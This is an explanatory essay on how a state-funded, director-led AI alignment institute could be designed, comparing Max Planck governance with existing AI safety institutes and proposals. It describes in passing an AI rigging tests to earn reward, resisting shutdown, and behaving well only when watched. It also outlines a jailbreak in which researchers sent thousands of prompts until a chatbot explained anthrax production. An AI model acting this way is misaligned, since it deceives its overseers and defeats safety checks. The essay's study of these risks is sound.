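# Designing a publicly funded, autonomous institute for AI alignment research

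## What would a state-funded, director-led alignment institute be?

A state-funded, director-led alignment institute would be a public laboratory that studies whether AI systems do what people intend. Its senior scientists, not the ministry that funds it, would decide what to study. No such laboratory exists yet. Germany's Max Planck Society has run institutes in other sciences this way since 1948, and since 2023 several researchers and think tanks have proposed similar bodies for AI. The British and American governments' AI safety and security institutes, AISI and CAISI, differ from this model because each is part of a government department and answers to a minister.

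### The problem that alignment research works on

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and being able to tell whether it does. Both are hard. For example, a company might ask an AI system to repair a program that fails some of its automatic tests. The system's developer trained it by rewarding it whenever tests passed, because a computer can check test results quickly but cannot easily check whether code is good. The system could earn that reward by repairing the program, or by adding a few lines that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers, which is often less work. If training sometimes rewarded that trick, the system may well repeat it for the company, which would see every test pass and ship a program that is still broken.

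Nobody told the system to cheat, and it did satisfy the request as written. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) compares the general problem to one in contract theory, where one party relies on another, cannot concisely state everything it expects, and gets the letter of its instructions without the spirit. He calls the gap between what the first party intends and what the second optimises misalignment. In his worst case, the system acquires the goal of staying switched on, which helps with almost any other goal, and resists its operators when they try to shut it down. Bengio grants that researchers have no consensus on the most extreme risks, and that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, publicly disagrees. The broken program is a problem regardless of who is right about those risks.

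Some researchers work on this by changing the training so that it is harder for a system to earn reward through trickery. Others look inside the network for signs of what it is computing, a field called interpretability. In the example, they would search for a part of the system that responds to being tested. Others build checks around the finished system, such as tests that it can neither see nor edit.

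### Why do it outside the companies?

The companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, already employ people who do this work. The first argument for doing some of it elsewhere is commercial pressure. Bengio argues that investors expect rising revenue and market share, and that a firm could sacrifice some safety to deliver them. His example is an AI that cannot act on its own, which he considers safer but which would have far fewer commercial uses. He argues from incentives and names no company that has sacrificed safety this way. Customers dislike rigged tests, so a developer has a good commercial reason to fix that failure. The argument applies mainly to failures that customers do not notice, or that affect people who never bought the product.

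Commercial incentives may also affect which problems get attention. In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), the former British prime minister's policy organisation, warned that private firms might concentrate too heavily on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It wanted the state to fund other designs that people could interpret and control more easily. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) adds that safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from it regardless of who pays, so the market alone may underfund it.

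Competing firms also keep important discoveries secret, which Bengio thinks slows collective work on defences. Outsiders cannot check claims about a model they cannot examine. The same secrecy hinders an outside laboratory. Ho and colleagues warn that a laboratory may find it difficult to negotiate adequate access because a model's architecture and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are so valuable to its developer.

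Ho and colleagues also raise an objection that any such institute has to answer, which is that safety research may go best close to where the models are built, because researchers there understand the systems and the processes that produce them. An outside institute would pull scarce people away and could leave developers with too little in-house expertise. The objection is serious even though three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that stood to lose staff to such a project. Bengio was also an author. They suggest giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles, which would bring knowledge of current models into the institute, but also some of the companies' commercial interest. They leave open whether the project would be the most effective way to make progress.

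Bengio argues that the laboratory should also be independent of government, because public money can come with conditions. A government could try to exploit advances in AI for military or economic dominance, or against its domestic political opponents. One can infer from his argument that a laboratory inside the state would have little standing to refuse, though this depends on how much standing the law gives it.

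### What "director-led" means

A director-led institute is a research institute whose directors set their own programme and control their own staff and budget. The Max Planck Society is the model. According to its *Profile and vision*, the society has 84 institutes and facilities, a 2024 budget of €2.15 billion, and equal funding from the federal government and the German states. This funding is a core grant, which means it goes to the institution as a whole rather than to named projects. The institutes manage their own budgets and may add project money from third parties.

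The Max Planck Society appoints directors for their scientific record. *Director at Max Planck*, its page for prospective candidates, lists the criteria as scientific excellence, a visionary research programme and personal leadership "rather than seniority". Each director builds a department and chooses its topics. When the director retires, the Society closes the department and generally reopens it for a successor, who starts a different programme. The Society calls its founding ideas the Harnack Principle, after Adolf von Harnack, who proposed its predecessor in 1909. The principle is to choose directors with great care and then let them work without interference.

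The Max Planck Society reviews its institutes' work after it is done. Under the society's *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards*, a board of outside scientists usually meets at each institute every three years. The institute first writes a report on its work, then the board visits for several days and writes up its findings and recommendations. By the society's count, more than three-quarters of board members come from research institutions abroad. A director therefore faces two serious examinations, one before the appointment and one of the results, with a long period of freedom between them.

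### Four freedoms

Founders of public bodies like the word "autonomous", and it can mean almost anything from a separate logo to a separate constitution. For a research institute it comes down to four freedoms, which a government can grant or withhold one by one:

- who appoints the directors;
- who sets the research agenda;
- who decides what the researchers may publish;
- who can close the institute.

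Under the Max Planck Society's statutes, *Satzung der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft* (2020), a Senate appoints the directors. Up to five ministers or their deputies may sit in the Senate, where they are outnumbered by at least twelve elected senators and a number of scientists who are members by virtue of their office. The scientists' own assembly for the field can veto the appointment or removal of a director. The statutes cover the research agenda briefly, providing that the institutes conduct research "freely and independently".

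Publication needs separate treatment because a researcher can be free to choose a topic and still lack permission to share the result. The Max Planck precedent helps least here because the Society does basic research, most of which a government has little reason to keep quiet. A government does have reason to suppress a paper on how to bypass a model's safeguards.

The Max Planck Society's Senate can dissolve an institute by a two-thirds majority after hearing the scientists concerned. The Society's *Annual Report 2020* describes closing or reorienting institutes and departments as a regular part of its governance. Autonomy in this sense determines who can end the work and on what grounds, but it doesn't guarantee that an institute will last. The Society itself is a private-law association, and only its members can vote to dissolve it, by a three-quarters majority at an extraordinary meeting.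 The federal and state governments could still stop funding it, which its statutes cannot prevent.

### The nearest proposals

The four proposals that come closest to such an institute for AI draw on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory; ITER, the fusion project; or ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research. None uses the Max Planck Society as its model.

Bengio wants a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, "independent from any government" but "mostly publicly funded", under a multilateral umbrella organisation. Their mission would be to defend humanity against AI systems that have escaped control or were built to do harm. This mission is wider than alignment research and includes building defensive AI more intelligent than the systems it would counter, so the laboratories would work at the frontier of AI.

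TBI proposed a British national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, interpret and learn to control the most capable models. It would in time become the "brain" of a national and then an international regulator. To indicate scale, TBI cited the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind spent before its merger within Google. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would be an international collaboration of leading researchers, with large computing resources and access to models by agreement with developers. They say that it would not have to belong to governments, as CERN and ITER do.

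The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It describes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would also build applications and hardware. CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. At least a quarter of the institution's resources would go to research into interpretability, reliability and similar foundations. Much of the rest is industrial policy. By comparison, the Max Planck Society's entire 2024 budget averages about €26 million for each of its institutes and facilities.

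| Proposal | Who appoints | Who sets the agenda | Who may publish | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio: network of laboratories | Not specified | One fixed mission; laboratories try different approaches, an umbrella body coordinates | Much of the work stays confidential within the network | Not specified |
| TBI: Sentinel | Not specified; a technical expert should lead | Three set objectives, tied to regulation | Tight information security; some tests stay private | Not specified |
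| Ho and colleagues: AI Safety Project | Not specified | The project's leaders and governing bodies | Safety findings public, after internal review | Not specified |
| CFG: CERN for AI | A board of national politicians appoints the head | Programme directors, within the board's strategy | Open by default; the board approves major releases | Programmes end after 5–7 years; closure of the whole not specified |

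The gaps in the table matter more than the entries. Three of the four proposals describe a mission and the resources for it but don't say who would hire the director. TBI comes closest to an answer. It calls for a technical expert, for instance the leader of a frontier company's laboratory, with freedom from bureaucracy that Parliament should guarantee by law if necessary. Such a person would know the models but would also come from the companies whose models Sentinel was meant to examine. The institute would therefore be more independent of ministers but less independent of developers.

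CFG would have politicians choose the institute's director. Each member country would nominate a representative to a board, which would appoint the executive director and could replace him or her. CFG argues that AI is already political and that a seemingly neutral board would only invite hidden influence. It also recognizes the risk of open political control, citing the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council as bodies that political interference has hampered. To limit that risk, it would confine the board to strategy and leave daily decisions to the staff. But the executive director could appoint and dismiss the rest of the leadership, and would depend on the politicians for his or her own post. The Max Planck statutes offer an alternative to both open and hidden political control, because ministers take part openly but cannot outvote the scientists.

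CFG's plan would give its programme directors less control over the agenda than Max Planck gives its directors, despite promising them "remarkable freedom" to award grants and choose partners. They would have no layer of management between them and the leadership, but each would first spend three months defending a plan, including measures of success and checkpoints, before independent experts and the leadership. The programme would end after five to seven years. This is ARIA's method, and it relies on a well-argued project. Under the Harnack Principle, Max Planck instead trusts a person, who may drop the original project in the second year because a better one has turned up. Requiring a programme director to know in advance what success would look like is fair for building a secure data centre, but nobody may yet be able to specify that for finding out whether a model is hiding something.

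TBI would constrain the research agenda even more. It argues that "regulation is research; research is regulation", because new capabilities keep turning up in existing models and a regulator cannot write rules for systems that nobody has studied. If that is right, researchers must take up the regulator's questions as they arise, which leaves a director less freedom. It is also a reasonable argument for keeping the laboratory inside government. But TBI wants one institution to have ARIA's freedom of action and serve as a regulator's research arm, and it does not say which role takes priority when a director's interests and the regulator's needs diverge.

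The proposals differ most on publication. Bengio wants much of the research withheld from the usual academic channels, since criminals, or a rogue system with access to the internet, could read about a defence and design an attack around it. His laboratories would share results with one another, and some safety methods with all countries. Ho and colleagues would instead publish safety findings for international use, and they suggest restricting information and reviewing work internally to protect sensitive material while keeping adequate scientific scrutiny. CFG makes secrecy the exception and would consider closing any team that hides information without a clear security reason, although its most sensitive programmes would work in-house with very little outside collaboration.

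Bengio's laboratories would thus be the most independent from any single government, but also the least free to publish. Limits on publishing are a particular problem for a director-led institute. Max Planck can leave its directors alone because outside scientists judge their work every few years. An institute that kept most of its results secret would have to recruit reviewers from the few people with permission to see them, many of whom would work for the same governments or laboratories, and the review would be a much weaker check. The model allows for some secrecy, but probably not as the normal condition.

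Closure gets the least attention. Bengio partly addresses it by proposing laboratories in several countries, so that if democracy failed in one, the laboratories in the others would carry on. This would protect the research effort but not the staff of the laboratory that closed. CFG asks for long funding commitments like those at the original CERN, whose member states, by CFG's account, pledge funding for at least seven years and can then in theory leave.

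## How do the institutes that governments run today differ from it?

Most of the proposals leave open who would hire the laboratory's director and who could close it. At the institutes that governments already run, the government hires the director and can close the institute. The two most relevant here are Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI is much closer to a research laboratory.

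### What AISI does

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI development surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November. AISI's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the central government website places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The discrepancy makes little difference to this comparison because a minister heads each department.

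AISI is best known for testing frontier models, often before their public release. The same newspaper report, as printed in The Indian Express, describes four of its researchers trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. After such a test, AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer tries to fix the weakness. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

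AISI also does its own research, some of it on alignment and some on control, meaning ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Its third task is advising ministers. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan describes AISI's role as building an evidence base on the risks of losing control of AI, so that the government can understand them. AISI's researchers therefore work primarily for the government, whereas a Max Planck director writes for other scientists.

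AISI cannot force a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, confirmed to The Times that the government would legislate to make the voluntary testing agreements mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. In November 2026 AISI still had no power to compel developers to hand over their models.

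### The American institute

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and has about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST has no regulatory authority and a long history of working with industry, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in a letter to congressional leaders. The institute worked in the same way, and in February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including companies, trade groups and civil society groups, to develop guidelines for measuring AI.

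By 2026 it was also working on national security. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes the institute's mission as collaborative research that helps companies and non-governmental organisations monitor and understand frontier AI. The senator also supports letting it work with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, on threats such as foreign states stealing AI technology. He assumes that the administration decides which agencies the institute may work with.

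The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much stronger American body. It could contact the National Security Advisor directly and issue threat warnings through the channels used for terrorism. It would also carry out and fund research into alignment and control. The proposal would bring the American institute closer to the British one in its research and its access to the top of government, but would not make it more independent.

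### How much freedom do they have?

The government appoints AISI's leaders. According to the advertisement for the top post, the AI Security Institute's *Director*, the director shapes strategy and international relationships, leads the institute's dealings with the national security community, and turns technical insight into "proportionate government action". A chief research officer shares the leadership. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-term government adviser who had helped to set AISI up, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. He had worked on the UK government's Ukraine and COVID-19 programmes before leading AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to the government's *Nate Burnikell*.

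These appointments make sense for an organisation that has to be useful to ministers, but they would be unusual at the Max Planck Society, which puts a candidate's scientific record first. CAISSI's leaders also serve whichever administration is in office.

Ministers set AISI's agenda in outline. When it opened in 2023, its task was to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 Kyle gave the institute its present name and a narrower remit in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said its scientists were studying weapons, cyber-attacks and how AI could undermine human control, and were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

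The change did alignment research no harm and may have helped it. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, interpreted it as a shift towards catastrophic risks, and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping control over very capable systems. But a minister who can remove bias from the institute's agenda in a speech could also remove alignment.

Within that outline, AISI's senior researchers have considerable freedom. *Research Director*, another of its job advertisements, offers the successful candidate one of three technical teams (safeguards, cyber and autonomous systems, or control) or the chance to propose and build a new one. The director sets the team's vision. The job is fairly similar to running a department at a Max Planck institute, and differs mainly in who can overrule the director and how easily.

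The AI Security Institute publishes a good deal, sometimes quickly. It released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Other results took longer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends in its tests, drew on two years of testing. Some details, such as how to break a model's safeguards, have to stay private. However, a habit of publishing protects researchers less than a right to publish, which would still hold if a minister objected.

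Neither institute decides whether it survives. AISI is a directorate with no legal existence apart from its department, so ministers can merge or close it without the hearing that Max Planck's scientists would get. Governments have already renamed AISI once and its American counterpart twice.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays for alignment research by people it does not employ. Its grant fund, the Alignment Project, had £27 million available for about 60 projects in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Recipients may also get computing time and advice from AISI's scientists. The subjects include computational complexity (the study of how much computation a problem requires), game theory and cognitive science.

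Applicants propose their own topics, experts review the proposals, and AISI runs the selection. An advisory board that includes Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser leads the project. Scientists therefore have more say over these grants than over AISI's own remit.

The Alignment Project supports independent researchers, but its grants are much smaller and narrower than what a Max Planck director receives, and none is a core grant. Projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, and dividing the fund by the number of projects gives about £450,000 each. That could pay a few researchers for a few years to answer a question they have already described, but it would not let a director build a department and change its direction when the first idea fails.

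Part of the money comes from the companies whose models AISI tests. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers, together with philanthropies and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the grant does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted.

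This safeguards that round, because OpenAI could not have steered applicants towards topics that suited it if they had applied before its money arrived. The safeguard is weaker for later rounds, because applicants and reviewers now know who the backers are, and a fund that gets a fifth of its money from one company has a reason to keep that company happy. None of this shows that OpenAI has influenced a decision.

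A less obvious problem is how the work gets divided. OpenAI argues that frontier companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit a company's plans. Many theorists would agree, and would choose those topics anyway. But if all alignment research were divided this way, only the companies would study the alignment of their own best models, and outside work on topics such as game theory, however good, would be unlikely to produce findings that embarrass a company like OpenAI.

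"Independent" here mostly means that the researchers work outside the companies, though companies may still pay for some of the work. A director-led institute could accept the same kind of donation, but a core grant from the state would make it easier to refuse.

### A letter to the Prime Minister

In November 2026, AISI warned the government about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors without human involvement. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence these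 would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported.

The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also reported that the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. According to the magazine, neither company had handed the whole process of developing a model over to AI, and Anthropic had seen no case of fully autonomous development.

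Partial automation could also cause trouble. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, developers will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Mistakes that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. Outsiders would also struggle to notice these problems, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

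The letter has important caveats. Much of the evidence consists of the developers' own measurements. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could current systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, adds that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

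The letter is dated 29 November. The next day the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, quoted it to a parliamentary committee and asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign it during Britain's presidency in 2027.

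An outside institute could hardly hope for a faster or more prominent response. The letter also shows that AISI's officials will tell a Prime Minister that the methods for keeping AI safe may not be good enough, even when talking about companies whose goodwill they depend on. This is evidence against the idea that a body inside government can only be reassuring.

But Burnham wanted people to read this letter, because it supported a policy he was announcing the same day. A letter like this would have fitted badly with Kyle's Munich speech, which he opened by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", though he might still have allowed it. The freedom to publish is meant for publishing against a Prime Minister's wishes, and a letter published at a Prime Minister's request cannot show whether AISI could do that.

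The letter also brought AISI more work. Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the developers, and the government promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. AISI plans to draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. All of this may be worth doing, but a research director might have preferred to leave it to someone else.

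### Why did its chief scientist start a nonprofit?

Geoffrey Irving worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit alignment laboratory first called Sequent. It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a smaller nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. The launch announcement still gave Irving's AISI title, but AISI's careers page now lists him as its former chief scientist.

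Resolution's founders think that most alignment work at the companies is reactive, fixing failures without explaining when the fixes themselves will fail. Before anyone trains a system more capable than people, they want reasons to expect that its good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations that nobody can test. One such reason would be a mathematical guarantee that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, provided that training runs for long enough on enough data. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks either, but hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. The founders admit that each of their approaches could fail, so they want to try several at once.

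Under their plan, the laboratory would run much like a director-led institute. A handful of research directors will have "substantial autonomy" over their research, their team's culture and their hiring. These directors will report to Irving, which gives them less freedom than a Max Planck director has. Resolution will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could also help someone do harm.

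Resolution is privately funded. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, with another $52 million if hiring goes well and the laboratory needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, calls this its largest AI safety grant in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own donation, the full grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, and it goes to a single organisation. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

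The announcement contains no complaint about AISI, so it gives no reason to read Irving's departure as a verdict on working for the government. The founders argue for independence from AI companies, and they give two reasons for not joining one. First, they "might need to yell" if they find only obstacles to alignment, and they can be louder about it from outside. Second, researchers at companies get drawn into urgent work on current systems, so too many of them end up pursuing the same few ideas.

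Both reasons apply to a ministry to some extent. AISI's letter shows that officials can raise an alarm, although in that case the Prime Minister decided that the public should hear it. The pull towards urgent work is probably stronger. A government that has just suffered a cyber-attack will want its AI experts to work on cyber-attacks, and it will be hard to argue that a proof about neural networks should come first.

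Still, AISI did employ these researchers, and its alignment team ran the Alignment Project, whose subjects are often quite theoretical. A ministry can start this kind of research, but will find it harder to keep when a philanthropist offers a much larger budget and, as Resolution does, pay well above nonprofit and academic norms. A publicly funded institute outside the ministry would face the same competition, and autonomy alone might not be enough to win it.

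Resolution also depends on one funder for all its initial money, a weakness that a public institute might avoid. That funder could end the laboratory by declining to renew the grant. The founders hope to raise larger sums from several sources once they have results. A government can also withdraw its money, but more than one government funds Max Planck.

### Public money outside the ministry

Some governments already pay for AI safety research without running it. The British government funds ARIA, an arm's-length body run by its own board. ARIA planned to fund a new research organisation through its Safeguarded AI programme. In a Guardian interview summarised by DigiconAsia, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, warned that economic incentives could push companies to deploy powerful AI before the science of making it safe had caught up. He wanted monitoring and restrictions in the meantime,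 because guarantees of reliability might come too late.

Canada runs an AI safety research programme through CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, rather than doing all the work in a ministry. CIFAR and ARIA also both support the Alignment Project. These arrangements put some distance between ministers and researchers, but they are less like a director-led institute in other ways, since ARIA's directors manage research programmes that other people carry out.

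### The case for staying inside government

One good reason to keep such work inside the state is access to secret intelligence. Someone who tests whether a model could help an amateur build a weapon needs to know which steps amateurs find difficult, and some of that knowledge is secret. AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies and works with them to prepare for new threats. A former interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said that MI5, GCHQ and AISI should be thinking about AI systems that evade human control, according to the House of Lords Library.

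A government can also bring people together. AISI began with a Prime Minister inviting three chief executives to his office. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that when the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI, British ministers raised this with the American government and the companies, including at a royal gathering of AI developers in Scotland. Other governments also want to work with AISI. Its agreement with Australia's institute provides for sharing information about frontier models and may lead to staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. An outside institute could ask a minister to negotiate for it, but the minister would have less reason to make that a priority.

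AISI also has direct access to ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, and its founding director went on to a senior post in the science ministry, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. People who know the latest test results can therefore explain them to policymakers without waiting for a paper. But it is awkward to criticise a Prime Minister's policy in public while advising him in private, so an institute whose leaders advise him will probably criticise it less.

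Being inside government can make an institute faster. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings within a week. It already had a team of testers and agreements with the developers. Government is not always the faster route, though. Outside government, Resolution took six weeks to go from first conversation to grant.

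These advantages are greatest for testing and advice. A mathematician trying to prove that a training method is safe does not need access to secret intelligence or the Prime Minister. The government could therefore leave AISI's testers where they are and put long-term alignment research somewhere else.

The best reply is that testing and alignment research help each other. Suppose a tester finds that a model behaves well only when it detects that someone is watching. An alignment researcher would want to know what in the training caused this. They would get further by working with the tester and the model than by reading a short public report a year later. If the researcher then finds a possible cause, the tester can look for it in other models. Irving made a similar point in a testimonial for AISI's careers page, calling it "extremely motivating" to work alongside experts in policy and the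 civil service. His testimonial should be read with some caution, because employers rarely publish criticism on their careers pages and he has since left. An outside institute would need some other way to get this contact, such as sharing staff with AISI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would keep AISI inside government. They think it has been highly effective but can no longer take early access to models for granted, so they want it to rely less on testing models before release. Among other things, they suggest that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for others. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation tool, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's standard. AISI could also help decide what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI systems in critical infrastructure. The two acknowledge that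 this would go beyond AISI's role as a security research body and would need a political decision.

They also want AISI to partner with ARIA to do more research on neglected problems, such as AI verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They argue that AISI could act as an honest broker on such questions because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

They also say that AISI's technical staff are its most important asset, and that it should not overstretch them by becoming a research funder or by leading the use of AI in public services. But AISI already funds research through the Alignment Project, and several of the people who ran that fund have moved to Resolution. If AISI followed this advice, the government would have to move the grants to another body or stop funding alignment research outside the companies.

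## Who could choose the directors when researchers disagree about what good work is?

A government that moved long-term alignment research out of its ministry would need someone to choose the directors. The Max Planck Society leaves that choice to other scientists. Because it interferes so little after an appointment, its main protection against bad work is choosing the right person, which requires experts who can tell good work from bad. Alignment researchers often call their own field pre-paradigmatic. If they are right, its experts do not yet share standards for making that judgment.

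### A field before its first paradigm

The term "paradigm" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm in his sense is a piece of research so successful that a community takes it as the model for later work. It gives researchers puzzles to solve, tools for solving them and a shared idea of what a solution looks like. Kuhn called this later work "normal science", and most scientists spend their whole careers on it.

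Before its first paradigm, a field consists of competing schools. One of Kuhn's examples was optics before Newton. Some scholars thought light consisted of particles leaving an object, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye. Each school concentrated on the effects its own theory explained best. Nobody could take the foundations for granted, so anyone who wrote a serious book on light had to start from the beginning. This period ends when one school produces work good enough to attract most of the next generation of researchers.

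In normal science, a referee can judge whether a candidate has solved a recognised puzzle by accepted methods. Before a field has a paradigm, the referee also has to decide whether the puzzle was worth solving, and will usually apply the standards of their own school. A competent and honest referee may therefore reject everything that another school produces.

Kuhn drew mostly on the history of physics and chemistry, and alignment may not develop the same way. But his account suggests checking whether researchers agree on the problem, the methods and what counts as a result.

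### Does alignment still fit the description?

In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, describes a field whose researchers generally agree on a cluster of problems but not on concepts, theories or methods. Other researchers disagree even about what the problem is. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is a question about governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt that anyone can reach a fully aligned end state, because nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. Someone who agreed with LaCroix might think a proof about neural networks answers a minor question, and might want a political scientist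 among the directors.

The most detailed evidence on methods comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025). They invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on key papers in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. From a list of 105 research areas, respondents rated the ones they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

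The respondents agreed most about evaluation and monitoring. Fourteen people rated the importance of research on evaluation methods, and their ratings averaged 4.14 with a variance of only 0.44. The variance would be 0 if everyone gave the same rating, and about 2 if the ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which involves trying to identify the parts of a network that perform a particular computation. Their ratings had a variance of 2.95, so some of them must have rated it near the top of the scale and others near the bottom. Twelve people disagreed almost as much about the importance of building AI systems that are verifiable by design, and slightly more about whether it was tractable.

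The respondents agreed that validating and applying interpretability methods was important, with an average of 4.38 and a variance of 0.55. They disagreed about the value of research on the foundations of interpretability, which had an average of 3.38 and a variance of 2.55.

These results partly support the view that some areas have left Kuhn's early stage. National institutes that share AISI's Inspect tool can run the same test on the same model and compare scores. Interpretability researchers can check one another's claims on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Researchers had no shared system to test when they could only reason about imagined future ones.

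But people can agree that evaluation deserves money and still disagree about whether a particular test measures deception. Some respondents wanted to borrow methods from experimental psychology, such as checking that a test measures what it claims to and controlling for other explanations. That suggests they were not satisfied with the methods they had.

O'Brien and colleagues had enough ratings to rank 76 areas, and three branches of learning theory took the last three places. Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training, came 50th. Timaeus does similar work, and Coefficient Giving funded Resolution despite the area's low rank. Part of the difference comes from the survey's question. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that $10 million over two years suits developing a test better than a long theoretical programme. Still, a committee choosing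 directors would face the same disagreement between people who want useful results soon and people who think that only theory will be enough.

The survey is small and only a rough guide. About a tenth of the invited researchers answered, and only three people rated each of the lowest-rated areas. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check whether respondents favoured their own specialities. The survey also predates most of the models now in use.

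Alignment in 2026 therefore partly fits Kuhn's description. Researchers who test models share tools and mostly agree that their work matters. Those who try to explain why models behave as they do, or to prove how they will behave, disagree about which work is worth doing. An institute that hired only where experts agreed would mainly hire people who test models, as AISI already does. Experts agree least about the long-term research that a separate institute would be set up to do.

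### How Max Planck appoints a director

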